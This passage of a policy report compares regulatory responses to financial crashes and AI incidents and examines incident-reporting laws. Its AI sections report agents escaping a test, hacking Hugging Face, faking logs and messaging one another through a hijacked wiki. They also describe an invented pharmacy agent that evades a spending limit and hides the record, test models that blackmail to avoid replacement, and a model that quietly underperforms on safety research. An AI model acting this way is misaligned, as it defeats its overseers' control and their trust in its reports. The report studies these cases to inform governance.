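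On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed scrapping the 2012 rule and running the system itself with money from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026) reports that firms would still have to supply largely the same data. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) notes that Citadel and several exchanges had supported public funding, which would mean the industry no longer had to pay for the system.

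Both remedies came from the same regulator after the same crash, so legal authority alone can't explain why one took so much longer. The exchanges wanted the halts, which were cheap and easy to test. The audit trail required dozens of exchanges and many brokers to send compatible data every day and agree on who would pay. A requirement to preserve AI agents' logs would probably resemble the audit trail more than the halts, especially if the logs contained customers' private information.

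### The trader charged five years later

In April 2015 British authorities arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, at the request of the United States. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them so that others misjudge supply or demand. The arrest surprised many people because the official explanation of the flash crash had not mentioned him.

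The authorities said only that Sarao had contributed to the crash. According to City AM's *Three surprising takes from the “flash crash” trader Navinder Singh Sarao*, they reconciled this with their earlier account by arguing that his orders helped explain why one large sale had such an effect. The CFTC (2016) later announced that he had admitted manipulating the futures market on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash.

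The admission establishes that he broke the law that day, but not how much of the crash he caused. He successfully manipulated the market on at least 11 other days without a similar crash, so his orders alone were not enough to cause one, though they may have made a fragile market worse. *The UK Flash Crash Spoofer Case Brings More Questions Than Answers* (2015), by the brokerage firm Themis Trading, presents it as more troubling that regulators had let the manipulation continue for five years.

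After the explosion at West, a finding of arson gave opponents an argument against the new chemical rules. The charge against Sarao threatened the trading halts much less. The halts had been operating for years, and a pause is useful whether a price collapses because of a criminal, a badly designed program or several programs reacting to one another.

### Knight Capital and the rules on either side of its failure

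In late July 2012 Knight Capital, a large American brokerage, installed new trading software incorrectly. On 1 August some orders activated an old, defective function that Knight had never removed. The function could not recognise when an order was complete, so it kept sending more. According to the SEC (2013), Knight sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212. It lost over $460 million. Before the market opened that day, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

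The SEC had already adopted a rule in 2010 requiring brokers with direct market access to have controls that would stop erroneous orders. In October 2013 it enforced the rule for the first time, fining Knight $12 million. The rule had not prevented Knight's loss, but it allowed the SEC to punish the company without new legislation.

In November 2014, 27 months after Knight's loss, the SEC adopted Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and other central parts of the market to test their systems and report serious failures. The loss was one of several technical failures that led to the regulation, but the regulation did not cover ordinary brokers like Knight. The SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers in 2023 and withdrew the proposal in 2025.

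### Why some remedies come faster

| Shock | What was ready | Time to a binding measure | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, 2001 | Levitt's proposals and a Senate sponsor | None before WorldCom | Proposed rule |
| WorldCom, 2002 | A bill that had passed committee | 35 days | Lasting enforcement |
| Long-Term Capital Management, 1998 | Born's inquiry, without a powerful sponsor | 26 months | Binding rule that loosened regulation |
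| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Several older proposals, then the administration's plan | 22 months | Lasting enforcement, partly reversed in 2018 |
| Flash crash, 2010: trading halts | Existing halts for the whole market | 35 days | Lasting enforcement |
| Flash crash, 2010: audit trail | Separate, incomplete audit trails | 26 months, and 14 years to full operation | Lasting enforcement, now under revision |
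| Knight Capital, 2012 | A rule on brokers' controls, already in force | 27 months for Regulation SCI | Lasting enforcement |

An existing regulator can make a rule in fewer steps than Congress needs to pass a law. Three of the SEC's five commissioners can approve a rule, try it on a few hundred stocks and change it later. A controversial statute usually needs a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, and opponents can try to stop it at each step. A regulator can also adopt a technical fix before the larger argument is settled. The SEC could approve trading halts without deciding whether high-frequency trading was good for investors.

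But an agency's rule is not always faster than a statute. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took exactly as long after WorldCom's disclosure as the trading halts did after the flash crash, and Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue within three weeks of Lehman's bankruptcy. The audit trail was slow even though the SEC already had authority. The fast remedies all faced weak opposition, because either the industry wanted them or a crisis had overwhelmed resistance.

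A regulator with authority over AI agents could probably require something like a trading halt within months, such as an automatic pause when an agent takes far more actions than its task needs. Developers might readily accept this, since it would cost them little and protect them too. Without such a regulator, even a modest fix would need a statute, and an AI bill would have its best chance if, like Sarbanes's, it had already cleared a committee when the next incident happened.

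## Telling misalignment from misuse, malfunction and weak security

A rule about an AI system's own conduct, unlike a trading halt, is hard to justify without knowing what went wrong, and people can describe the same AI incident in different ways. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an internal test and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to label such events. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) attributed the intrusion to a "malfunction". A month later, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), which also covered incidents at Anthropic and Meta, described models acting beyond their intended constraints. Neither label is an official OECD view,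 but the first suggests that the product was unreliable and the second that its developer could not control it.

### Five questions about an incident

A single label leaves out much of what officials need to know, so it is better to answer five questions separately and note how certain each answer is.

1. **Who set the goal?** If a thief gives an agent the goal of emptying someone's bank account, the theft is misuse. If a company gives it an ordinary task and harm follows, the cause is still open.
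2. **Did anyone instruct the harmful act?** The goal can be innocent and the instruction malicious, as when an outsider hides a command in an email that the agent reads. Instructions can also cover only part of what happened. OpenAI had told its models to hack, but only within the test, as the San Francisco broadcaster KQED pointed out.
3. **Did the system recognise the act as out of bounds?** If its recorded reasoning mentions a rule and it then breaks that rule, a simple mistake is unlikely. If the reasoning never mentions the rule, the cause could be either malfunction or misalignment.
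4. **Did it conceal the act?** Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe a model that was supposed to update a web app. It produced a screenshot of a fake version instead. Concealment makes an honest error less likely, but many misaligned acts involve none.
5. **Would better security alone have prevented it?** The answer explains what made the act possible, but not why the system attempted it. Stronger locks would stop most intrusions, whether by people or by agents, so a "yes" does not rule out misalignment.

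An incident counts as misalignment if nobody told the system to take the harmful action and it did so to further some aim, such as finishing its task, rather than by mistake.

An incident can have several causes at once. An agent might delete a database by mistake and then falsify its report to hide the loss, adding misalignment to a malfunction. A criminal might direct an agent to steal one file, and the agent might disable a hospital's alarms to get it, adding misalignment to misuse. OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion showed a need for better alignment, better protection during tests and better monitoring. If each cause needs fixing, it is a mistake to argue about which one was the "real" cause.

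### What evidence exists and who holds it

Activity logs are the best evidence of who set the goal and who instructed the act. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list what investigators need from these logs: how people used the system, what actions the agent took, and any changes to its task or permissions. The developer and the company using the agent may each hold only part of this information. Records of safeguards and approvals help to show whether weak security was to blame, but they usually belong to the organization that such a finding would embarrass.

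Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is the most direct evidence of whether a system recognised a limit or meant to hide something, but it may leave out what determined the action. Ortega (2025) cautioned in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that no existing tool could reliably extract the reason for a model's output. Activity logs can also be false. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, outside investigators found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs. A log is therefore much stronger evidence if the agent could not have altered it.

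Training history, which only the developer has, can show whether the developer rewarded similar behaviour, for example by giving a model full marks for passing tests however it passed them. Rerunning the incident with copies of the agent can also separate malfunction from misalignment, if the restriction blocks the task in some runs but not in others. If the agent removed the restriction in 300 of 1,000 runs where the restriction blocked the task, but in only 2 of 1,000 where it did not, random error would not explain the difference.

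Outside investigators add credibility, but the terms of their access limit which questions they can answer. In the Hugging Face case, investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. So their findings are much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether better security would have stopped them. Ortega proposes giving a government agency the legal power to obtain extensive access to a model and the relevant documents, much as crash investigators can demand a flight recorder.

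Investigators need to secure evidence quickly. Signs of what led up to an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten before the company learns that anything happened, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act restricts what a provider may change in a "high-risk" system, such as one used in hiring, before informing the authorities. That duty doesn't extend to a general-purpose model as such.

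The victim may be the first to notice an incident but usually has the least evidence of what caused it. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. Until then, nobody outside OpenAI could have known whose agents were responsible.

### One invented incident, with and without the logs

Suppose a chain of pharmacies uses an agent to order medicines within a monthly spending limit. Before a holiday weekend, the chain tells the agent to make sure no shop runs out of anything. That night someone uses a manager's account to raise the limit, orders £3 million of stock and deletes the record of the change. Nobody is hurt, but the chain can't return most of the medicines.

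| Question | Without the agent's logs | With the agent's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | The chain asked for full shelves, but whoever placed the orders may have had another aim | The chain did, and the orders served its request |
| Did anyone instruct the act? | Unknown; the manager denies it | No; the logs contain no such instruction |
| Did the system recognise the act as out of bounds? | Unknown | Yes; its reasoning noted that only managers could raise the limit |
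| Did it conceal the act? | Someone deleted the record, as a fraudster would | Yes; it deleted the record after noting that an alert might cancel the orders |
| Would better security alone have prevented it? | Yes; a second login check would have stopped the orders | It would have stopped these orders, but perhaps not another attempt |
| Likely classification | Misuse, with weak security | Misalignment, with weak security |

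Without the logs, the police would reasonably suspect fraud, and the chain might suspend an innocent manager. The chain would then add a login check and consider the matter closed. The model's developer might never hear about the incident.

The logs could also have supported the first conclusion. If they had contained an email from a supplier with a hidden instruction to buy more stock, the incident would have been misuse. If the limit had never appeared in the agent's reasoning, investigators would have needed to rerun the situation to find out whether the agent had made a mistake.

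Official statistics will probably undercount misalignment for as long as most investigators lack logs of what the agent did. Police forces, insurers and security companies already have categories for fraud and stolen passwords, and those categories fit the outward facts of these incidents.

### What the law requires companies to report

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds:

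- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage, and in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, acts criminally without meaningful human oversight or evades control;
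- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed. It covers only deception that happens outside a test designed to elicit it and that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The legislature chose to make the law this narrow. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official analysis of the bill, late amendments made some kinds of incident count only if they actually cause harm. These amendments were among several changes meant to satisfy the bill's opponents.

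New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After its final amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), the act copies California's definition. A similar law in Illinois does too, so all three states have the same gap.

Arnold and Llerena tested the deception clause on the Hugging Face intrusion. They thought that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, and that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The catastrophic-risk condition was the hardest to meet, because the intrusion injured nobody and cost little. In August a California official told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". Both judgements came before investigators reported the faked logs, which strengthen the case for deception but do not settle whether the catastrophic-risk condition was met. Arnold and Llerena also object that a company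 must establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, even though reports are meant to help others discover such things.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies can show how they comply by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if they only reasonably suspect that it caused the breach. The code's examples include cyberattacks and the removal of a model's weights from secure storage, whether by a thief or by the model itself. A company can therefore report before deciding whether the cause was misuse or misalignment, but it must later provide a root-cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and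 outputs and any safeguards that failed.

| Event or requirement | California and New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company; nobody is hurt | Not reportable, unless the deception clause applies | Reportable within five days if the breach is serious |
| A model copies its own weights elsewhere; nobody is hurt | Not reportable, unless the deception clause applies | Reportable within five days |
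| An agent deceives its developer to evade monitoring; nobody is hurt | Reportable if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Not a category of its own |
| An agent loses control and someone dies | Reportable | Reportable within ten days |
| Explanation of the cause | A short statement of what happened | A root-cause analysis |

The EU code also has a weakness, because it gives priority to the AI Act's definitions. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A company could argue that a break-in with none of these results is not a serious incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had sent no formal report about one security incident, and that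 the law was not entirely clear about how serious an incident had to be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to send one another messages, and the case shows how the two systems differ. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the European Commission confirmed receiving a report but did not confirm when it received it. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the takeover.

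Probably none of these rules would cover the pharmacy incident. The agent deceived its user, not its developer, so the deception clause would not apply. In Europe, the developer would have to report the incident only if it learned of it and judged the breach or the financial loss to be serious.

Even a reported incident may not become public. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Officials could therefore learn of a serious case of misalignment that voters never hear about. Such a case would not be a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

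Ortega proposes a wider reporting duty, under which developers would set out in advance why a system is safe to release and then report any event that weakens that argument. This would cover many harmless cases of misalignment. But it would apply only to threats to national security from systems already released to the public, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that a broad duty could overwhelm regulators with poor reports. They would make reporting compulsory only for severe, narrowly defined events and encourage voluntary reports of the rest. That approach is sensible for ordinary product failures but less so for misalignment, where the developer has good reasons to keep quiet and may be the only one who knows.

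### Testing the criteria on real incidents

Officials also need criteria for deciding which incidents deserve urgent attention. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight and applied them to ten incidents. The first is whether AI contributed to the event. Some dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control, trigger escalation before any harm occurs. For others, escalation depends on severity, spread across borders, irreversibility, links with earlier incidents, and whether a near miss revealed a wider weakness.

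Five incidents qualified for escalation, meaning they needed an internationally coordinated response. Two others led to an alert, which is a call to share information or offer support, and three led to no response. In four of the five escalated cases, people used AI to do harm, through espionage, sexualised deepfakes and two Russian influence operations. The only case that the researchers classed as misalignment led to an alert. After a software project's maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution, the agent researched him and attacked him publicly. Nobody identified the agent's operator or the model it ran on, so it is hard to rule out that a person told it to do this.

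An alert may have been the right response to a public attack on one person. The test also covers only ten incidents, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. It still shows weaknesses in existing laws. Most legal triggers require confirmed harm, but a developer may see the dangerous act and never learn what harm followed. Some thresholds are too vague to measure, and others are too high to cover moderately serious events.

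Another weakness is that the laws treat each incident separately. Suppose agents built on one model evade spending limits at 200 companies and cost each of them £50,000. No single loss would interest a regulator, but together the losses come to £10 million and reveal a flaw in the model. EU rules already require financial firms to count together computer failures that share a root cause, but SB 53 has no such provision.

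Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because investigators can rarely determine it in the first days. They point out that international health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate. That is a precedent for requiring reports of harmful acts by AI agents before anyone knows the cause.

### Who gains from each description

While investigators work, other people are already explaining the incident in public. The political scientists Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell call this a framing contest. In *Crisis Exploitation* (2009), which draws on 15 cases, they argue that rival groups dispute how serious an event was, who was to blame and what should change. Some play it down as bad luck, while others treat it as a threat to arrangements worth defending or as proof that existing policy has failed. The cause matters both to office-holders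 trying to avoid blame and to critics trying to assign it, because leaders escape blame more easily when the cause seems external.

An AI incident can be described in at least four ways. Calling it a **crime** suits the developer, because it makes the developer a victim. It also suits the police and intelligence agencies, which already have the powers to respond. Because those powers already exist, calling it a crime weakens the case for new rules on AI, as the finding of arson in the fertilizer plant explosion in West, Texas, weakened the case for new chemical rules.

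Calling an incident a **security lapse** puts the blame on whoever left the system exposed, and the remedy is familiar and limited. This description also suits officials who have to defend an existing law. After the Hugging Face intrusion, California's emergency services office (Cal OES) told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The choice of institution to receive reports can also favour this description. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, SB 53 reports go to the state's cybersecurity centre, whose staff are likely to look first for a security problem.

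If the incident is described as a **product defect**, injured customers have a basis for suing and consumer regulators have a reason to act. The developer loses most from this description, because the fault lies in something it sold. But the description can suggest that compensation and repair are enough, which ignores the possibility that more capable models will behave worse.

Describing an incident as **loss of control** helps those who had already warned about it. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, told Mission Local that recent events had proved his critics wrong. Congressman Ro Khanna, who opposed the stricter bill, blamed the intrusion on reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for its results, and proposed a federal institute to regulate it. Both men attached a remedy they already favoured to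 the incident, as Kingdon would have predicted.

Developers do not always resist this description. OpenAI opposed Wiener's stricter bill but asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the intrusion, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a large company can also afford reporting duties better than its smaller competitors, and asking for modest rules may help it avoid harsher ones.

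The press often labels an incident before any investigation is complete. The AI Incident Database lists reports on the intrusion from the Guardian, Reuters and Wired that all refer to a "rogue" agent in their headlines. The word suggests loss of control, but, as in "rogue trader", it can also suggest one bad individual in an otherwise sound system.

Outsiders have a better chance of winning a framing contest if they can demonstrate the problem themselves. Shaffer Shane (2023), in *AI incidents and 'networked trouble'*, studied a 2020 dispute over how Twitter automatically cropped photographs. A user posted long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and the white senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, and the software cropped out Obama. Anyone could repeat the test with other faces, and many people did. Twitter later abandoned the software. The public can't repeat an incident that happens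 inside a developer's laboratory, so outsiders are less able to challenge the developer's account.

People may also blame a human more readily than a machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues asked people to assign blame for imaginary accidents in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less. The experiment involved cars rather than office agents, and it did not measure support for regulation. But if the same tendency applies, a developer could deflect much of the blame by showing that a human supervisor had also made a mistake.

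## AI incidents that led to other laws or to none

On 2 October 2023, two people in the United States were harmed in incidents involving AI. In San Francisco, a driverless taxi dragged an injured pedestrian along the street. In Aledo, Texas, 14-year-old Elliston Berry learned from a friend that pictures of her were on social media. A teenager had used AI to turn an innocent Instagram photo into a fake nude. California suspended the taxi company's permits 22 days later. Berry's case led to a federal law after more than 19 months.

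Officials treated the first case as a matter of road safety and the second as sexual abuse, and neither was misalignment. Governments have handled most other AI incidents the same way, by placing them in a policy area that already had its own laws and officials. There has been no such area for incidents that look more like misalignment.

### The Cruise robotaxi and the Take It Down Act

A human driver hit the San Francisco pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. This was a malfunction, because the software failed to detect where she was.

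California's Department of Motor Vehicles could respond without a new rule because companies needed its permission to run driverless cars. It accused Cruise of withholding the part of a video that showed the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

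The department also had better information than most officials who deal with AI. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that every company testing driverless cars on California's roads must report its collisions. The state also records how many miles the cars drive, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. For most other AI harms, researchers depend on press reports, which favour dramatic cases.

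Berry's family had no regulator to turn to. According to Senator Ted Cruz, she and her mother went to his office after Snapchat had refused for nearly a year to remove a fake picture of her. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 (Stepman, 2024, *Cruz Announces Bill to Crack Down on ‘Deepfake’ Revenge Porn*). The Senate passed it unanimously in two successive Congresses (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz-Klobuchar Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*), and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025.

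The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had a year to prepare, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did not begin enforcing the removal requirement until May 2026, more than two and a half years after Berry's ordeal.

Congress could pass the Take It Down Act without deciding anything difficult about AI. Ortutay (2025) reports in *Trump signs bipartisan Take It Down Act to fight ‘revenge porn’* that many states had already banned sexual deepfakes or revenge porn, and that Meta supported the bill. Digital rights groups thought the removal rules were too broad and open to abuse, but agreed that the harm was serious. The act applies equally to real photographs, so it is not a rule about an AI system's own conduct.

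### Teenagers' deaths and the chatbot laws

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intimate relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Most people first heard of his death in October 2024, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company.

In California, state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill on companion chatbots, SB 243, in January 2025. Garcia campaigned with him and testified at several hearings. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. As with WorldCom, the second case came when a bill was already under discussion. The final votes were 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate, according to Padilla's *First-in-the-Nation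 AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. The governor signed the bill on 13 October 2025, nearly 20 months after Setzer's death but less than 12 after Garcia's lawsuit made it widely known.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) allows a companion chatbot to operate only if its operator has a procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they made such referrals to crisis services. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

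SB 243 is closer to a misalignment law than its supporters' language suggests, because it restricts what a chatbot does even when nobody has told it to cause harm. But it deals with particular kinds of content, not whether a system evades instructions or supervision. It also exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations or internal research, an exemption that covers many of the AI agents whose misalignment most worries researchers.

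Padilla blamed the industry's incentive to capture young people's attention. The FTC also treated the matter as child protection. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It opened this inquiry under its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025).

Other states copied the approach quickly. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counts 11 states with such laws by June 2026. (MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives a total of 12 but names the same 11.) All 11 states require both reminders that the user is talking to a machine and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Kristen Mathews, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026), said of youth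 protection, "It's resonating most with people".

California went further in September 2026 with a law named after Adam Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires operators to alert parents if they detect a threat of self-harm. OpenAI, which Raine's parents had sued, supported the law.

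Politicians did not accept every proposal to protect children. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. In Congress, a Senate committee advanced four child-safety proposals in August 2026, some of them covering chatbots. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, the proposals conflicted with a package that the House had already passed.

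In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot about climate change. Belgium's minister for digital affairs called it a grave precedent, but no comparable wave of legislation followed. The man was an adult, the press withheld his full name, and few politicians anywhere had a chatbot bill ready.

### Grok and regulators that already had powers

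In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot Grok to "undress" women and children in photographs. Officials responded within days. French authorities began investigating after two lawmakers contacted prosecutors on 2 January, and India sent X a formal notice the same day. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, wrote to X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, as the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) reported. Indonesia blocked access to Grok.

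These governments mostly relied on existing laws. Britain had made it an offence in 2025 to create or request intimate images of someone without consent, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. The European Commission used its rules for online platforms to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks. But existing laws did not cover everything. The Australian regulator reviewed examples involving children and found that they did not meet the country's legal definition of child abuse material, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

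On 14 January, xAI, which develops Grok, said it had restricted the editing of images of real people and blocked some requests in places where the results were illegal. Malaysia and the Philippines, which had also cut off access to Grok, restored access, or promised to, after xAI made or pledged changes. The threat of losing users in a whole country probably helped persuade xAI to act, though it also faced public anger and possible fines.

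Final decisions took much longer than the first responses. Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

The officials' description of the case was reasonable. People had asked for the images, so this was misuse of a poorly protected product. But the quick response is a poor guide to how governments would respond to misalignment, because X's users had made the evidence public and anyone could see what was wrong with the images.

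### Espionage and Claude Mythos Preview

The next two cases were security cases involving the most capable AI models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. People chose the targets, but the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic did not name the victims.

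This was misuse, because people set the harmful goal. The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify, and a senior researcher from the company appeared at a hearing in December. Senator Chris Murphy argued that AI regulation had to become a national priority immediately. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being manipulated by people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence. The hearing dealt with cybersecurity, and the obvious remedies were better defences and faster sharing of information about attacks.

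In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at hacking, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Nobody had used it in an attack, but Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was much better at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

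Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview also described a sign of misalignment. In one test, researchers told an early version to try to escape from a closed computer environment. It escaped, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites without being asked. The bankers and officials worried about what criminals might do with such a model, and this behaviour would not have changed their immediate task of protecting banks.

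### Sydney, blackmail tests and covert underperformance

Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. In long conversations, it sometimes called itself Sydney and threatened users. In one well-known conversation, it told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had not intended this behaviour. Within days, the company limited conversations to five exchanges, and users mostly stopped seeing it.

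Sydney received heavy press coverage but seems to have led to no official inquiry. It could not carry out its threats, so many people found them funny. The quick fix also left officials with nothing to demand. People already worried about AI saw Sydney as a warning shot, because a large company had released a system whose behaviour it had failed to predict, while others saw an embarrassing bug. Each group could explain the absence of harm, either as luck or as evidence that there was little to fear.

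In May and June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which a model managed emails at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and several other companies' models did so in around 80 per cent. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding replacement, and said it knew of no such case in real use. Critics could therefore dismiss the result as a product of the test.

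No inquiry or law was clearly a response to the blackmail tests, but laboratory findings of this kind did reach officials more slowly. In June 2025 an expert group convened by Governor Newsom reported growing evidence of strategic deception by AI models. In July Senator Scott Wiener added safety reporting to SB 53, which became California's law on frontier developers. Its clause on deception is one of the few legal provisions anywhere that directly concern misalignment, though it does not apply to tests like Anthropic's. The experts had started work before the blackmail tests, so the tests probably strengthened a case that was already being made.

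OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that, outside tests, staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks and varied only their stated purpose. It completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as capabilities research, but about 10 per cent when OpenAI described it as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

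OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The company thought that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, would arguably have been right. A concealed failure is still serious, because developers increasingly use AI to study AI safety. No official response was evident a month later, but that is too soon to judge. Whether SB 53 required a report would depend on the law's catastrophic-risk condition.

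### Victims, regulators, remedies and offences

| Incident | How officials mainly treated it | Official response | Time to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, February 2023 | Not taken up | None evident | – |
| Cruise injury, October 2023 | Road safety | California suspended permits | 22 days |
| Deepfakes of Elliston Berry, October 2023 | Sexual abuse | Take It Down Act | 19 months |
| Sewell Setzer's death, public in October 2024 | Child safety | California's SB 243 | 12 months |
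| Blackmail tests, May 2025 | Expert evidence | None specific to the tests | – |
| Adam Raine's death, public in August 2025 | Child safety | California law named after him | 12 months |
| AI-run espionage, November 2025 | Cybersecurity | Congressional hearing | 1 month |
| Grok deepfakes, January 2026 | Illegal content | Investigations and temporary blocks | Days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | Meeting with banks | Days |
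| Covert underperformance, November 2026 | Not taken up | None evident after a month | – |

An identifiable victim seems to matter most for getting a new law. All three statutes in the table followed harm to a named teenager whose family campaigned or sued. Sydney and the Character.AI chatbot both expressed love for a user, and neither company wanted the result. Sydney's user was an adult journalist who came to no harm, while Setzer, the Character.AI user, was a child who died. AI was also more prominent in politics by the time of Setzer's case, so the two cases differ in more than the harm done.

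Having an existing regulator explains how quickly a government responds better than it explains whether the government responds at all. California could suspend Cruise's permits within weeks and Ofcom could investigate X within days, but Berry had to wait for Congress. The Cruise and Berry cases began on the same day, so differences in public mood cannot explain why one response was faster.

A simple remedy probably helped too. Legislators could understand a rule to remove a picture within 48 hours or refer someone to a crisis line, and companies could comply without redesigning their models. A rule that stops a model from quietly doing poor work is much harder to write. A simple remedy can also prevent legislation if a company adopts it before any government asks, as Microsoft did when it shortened Sydney's conversations.

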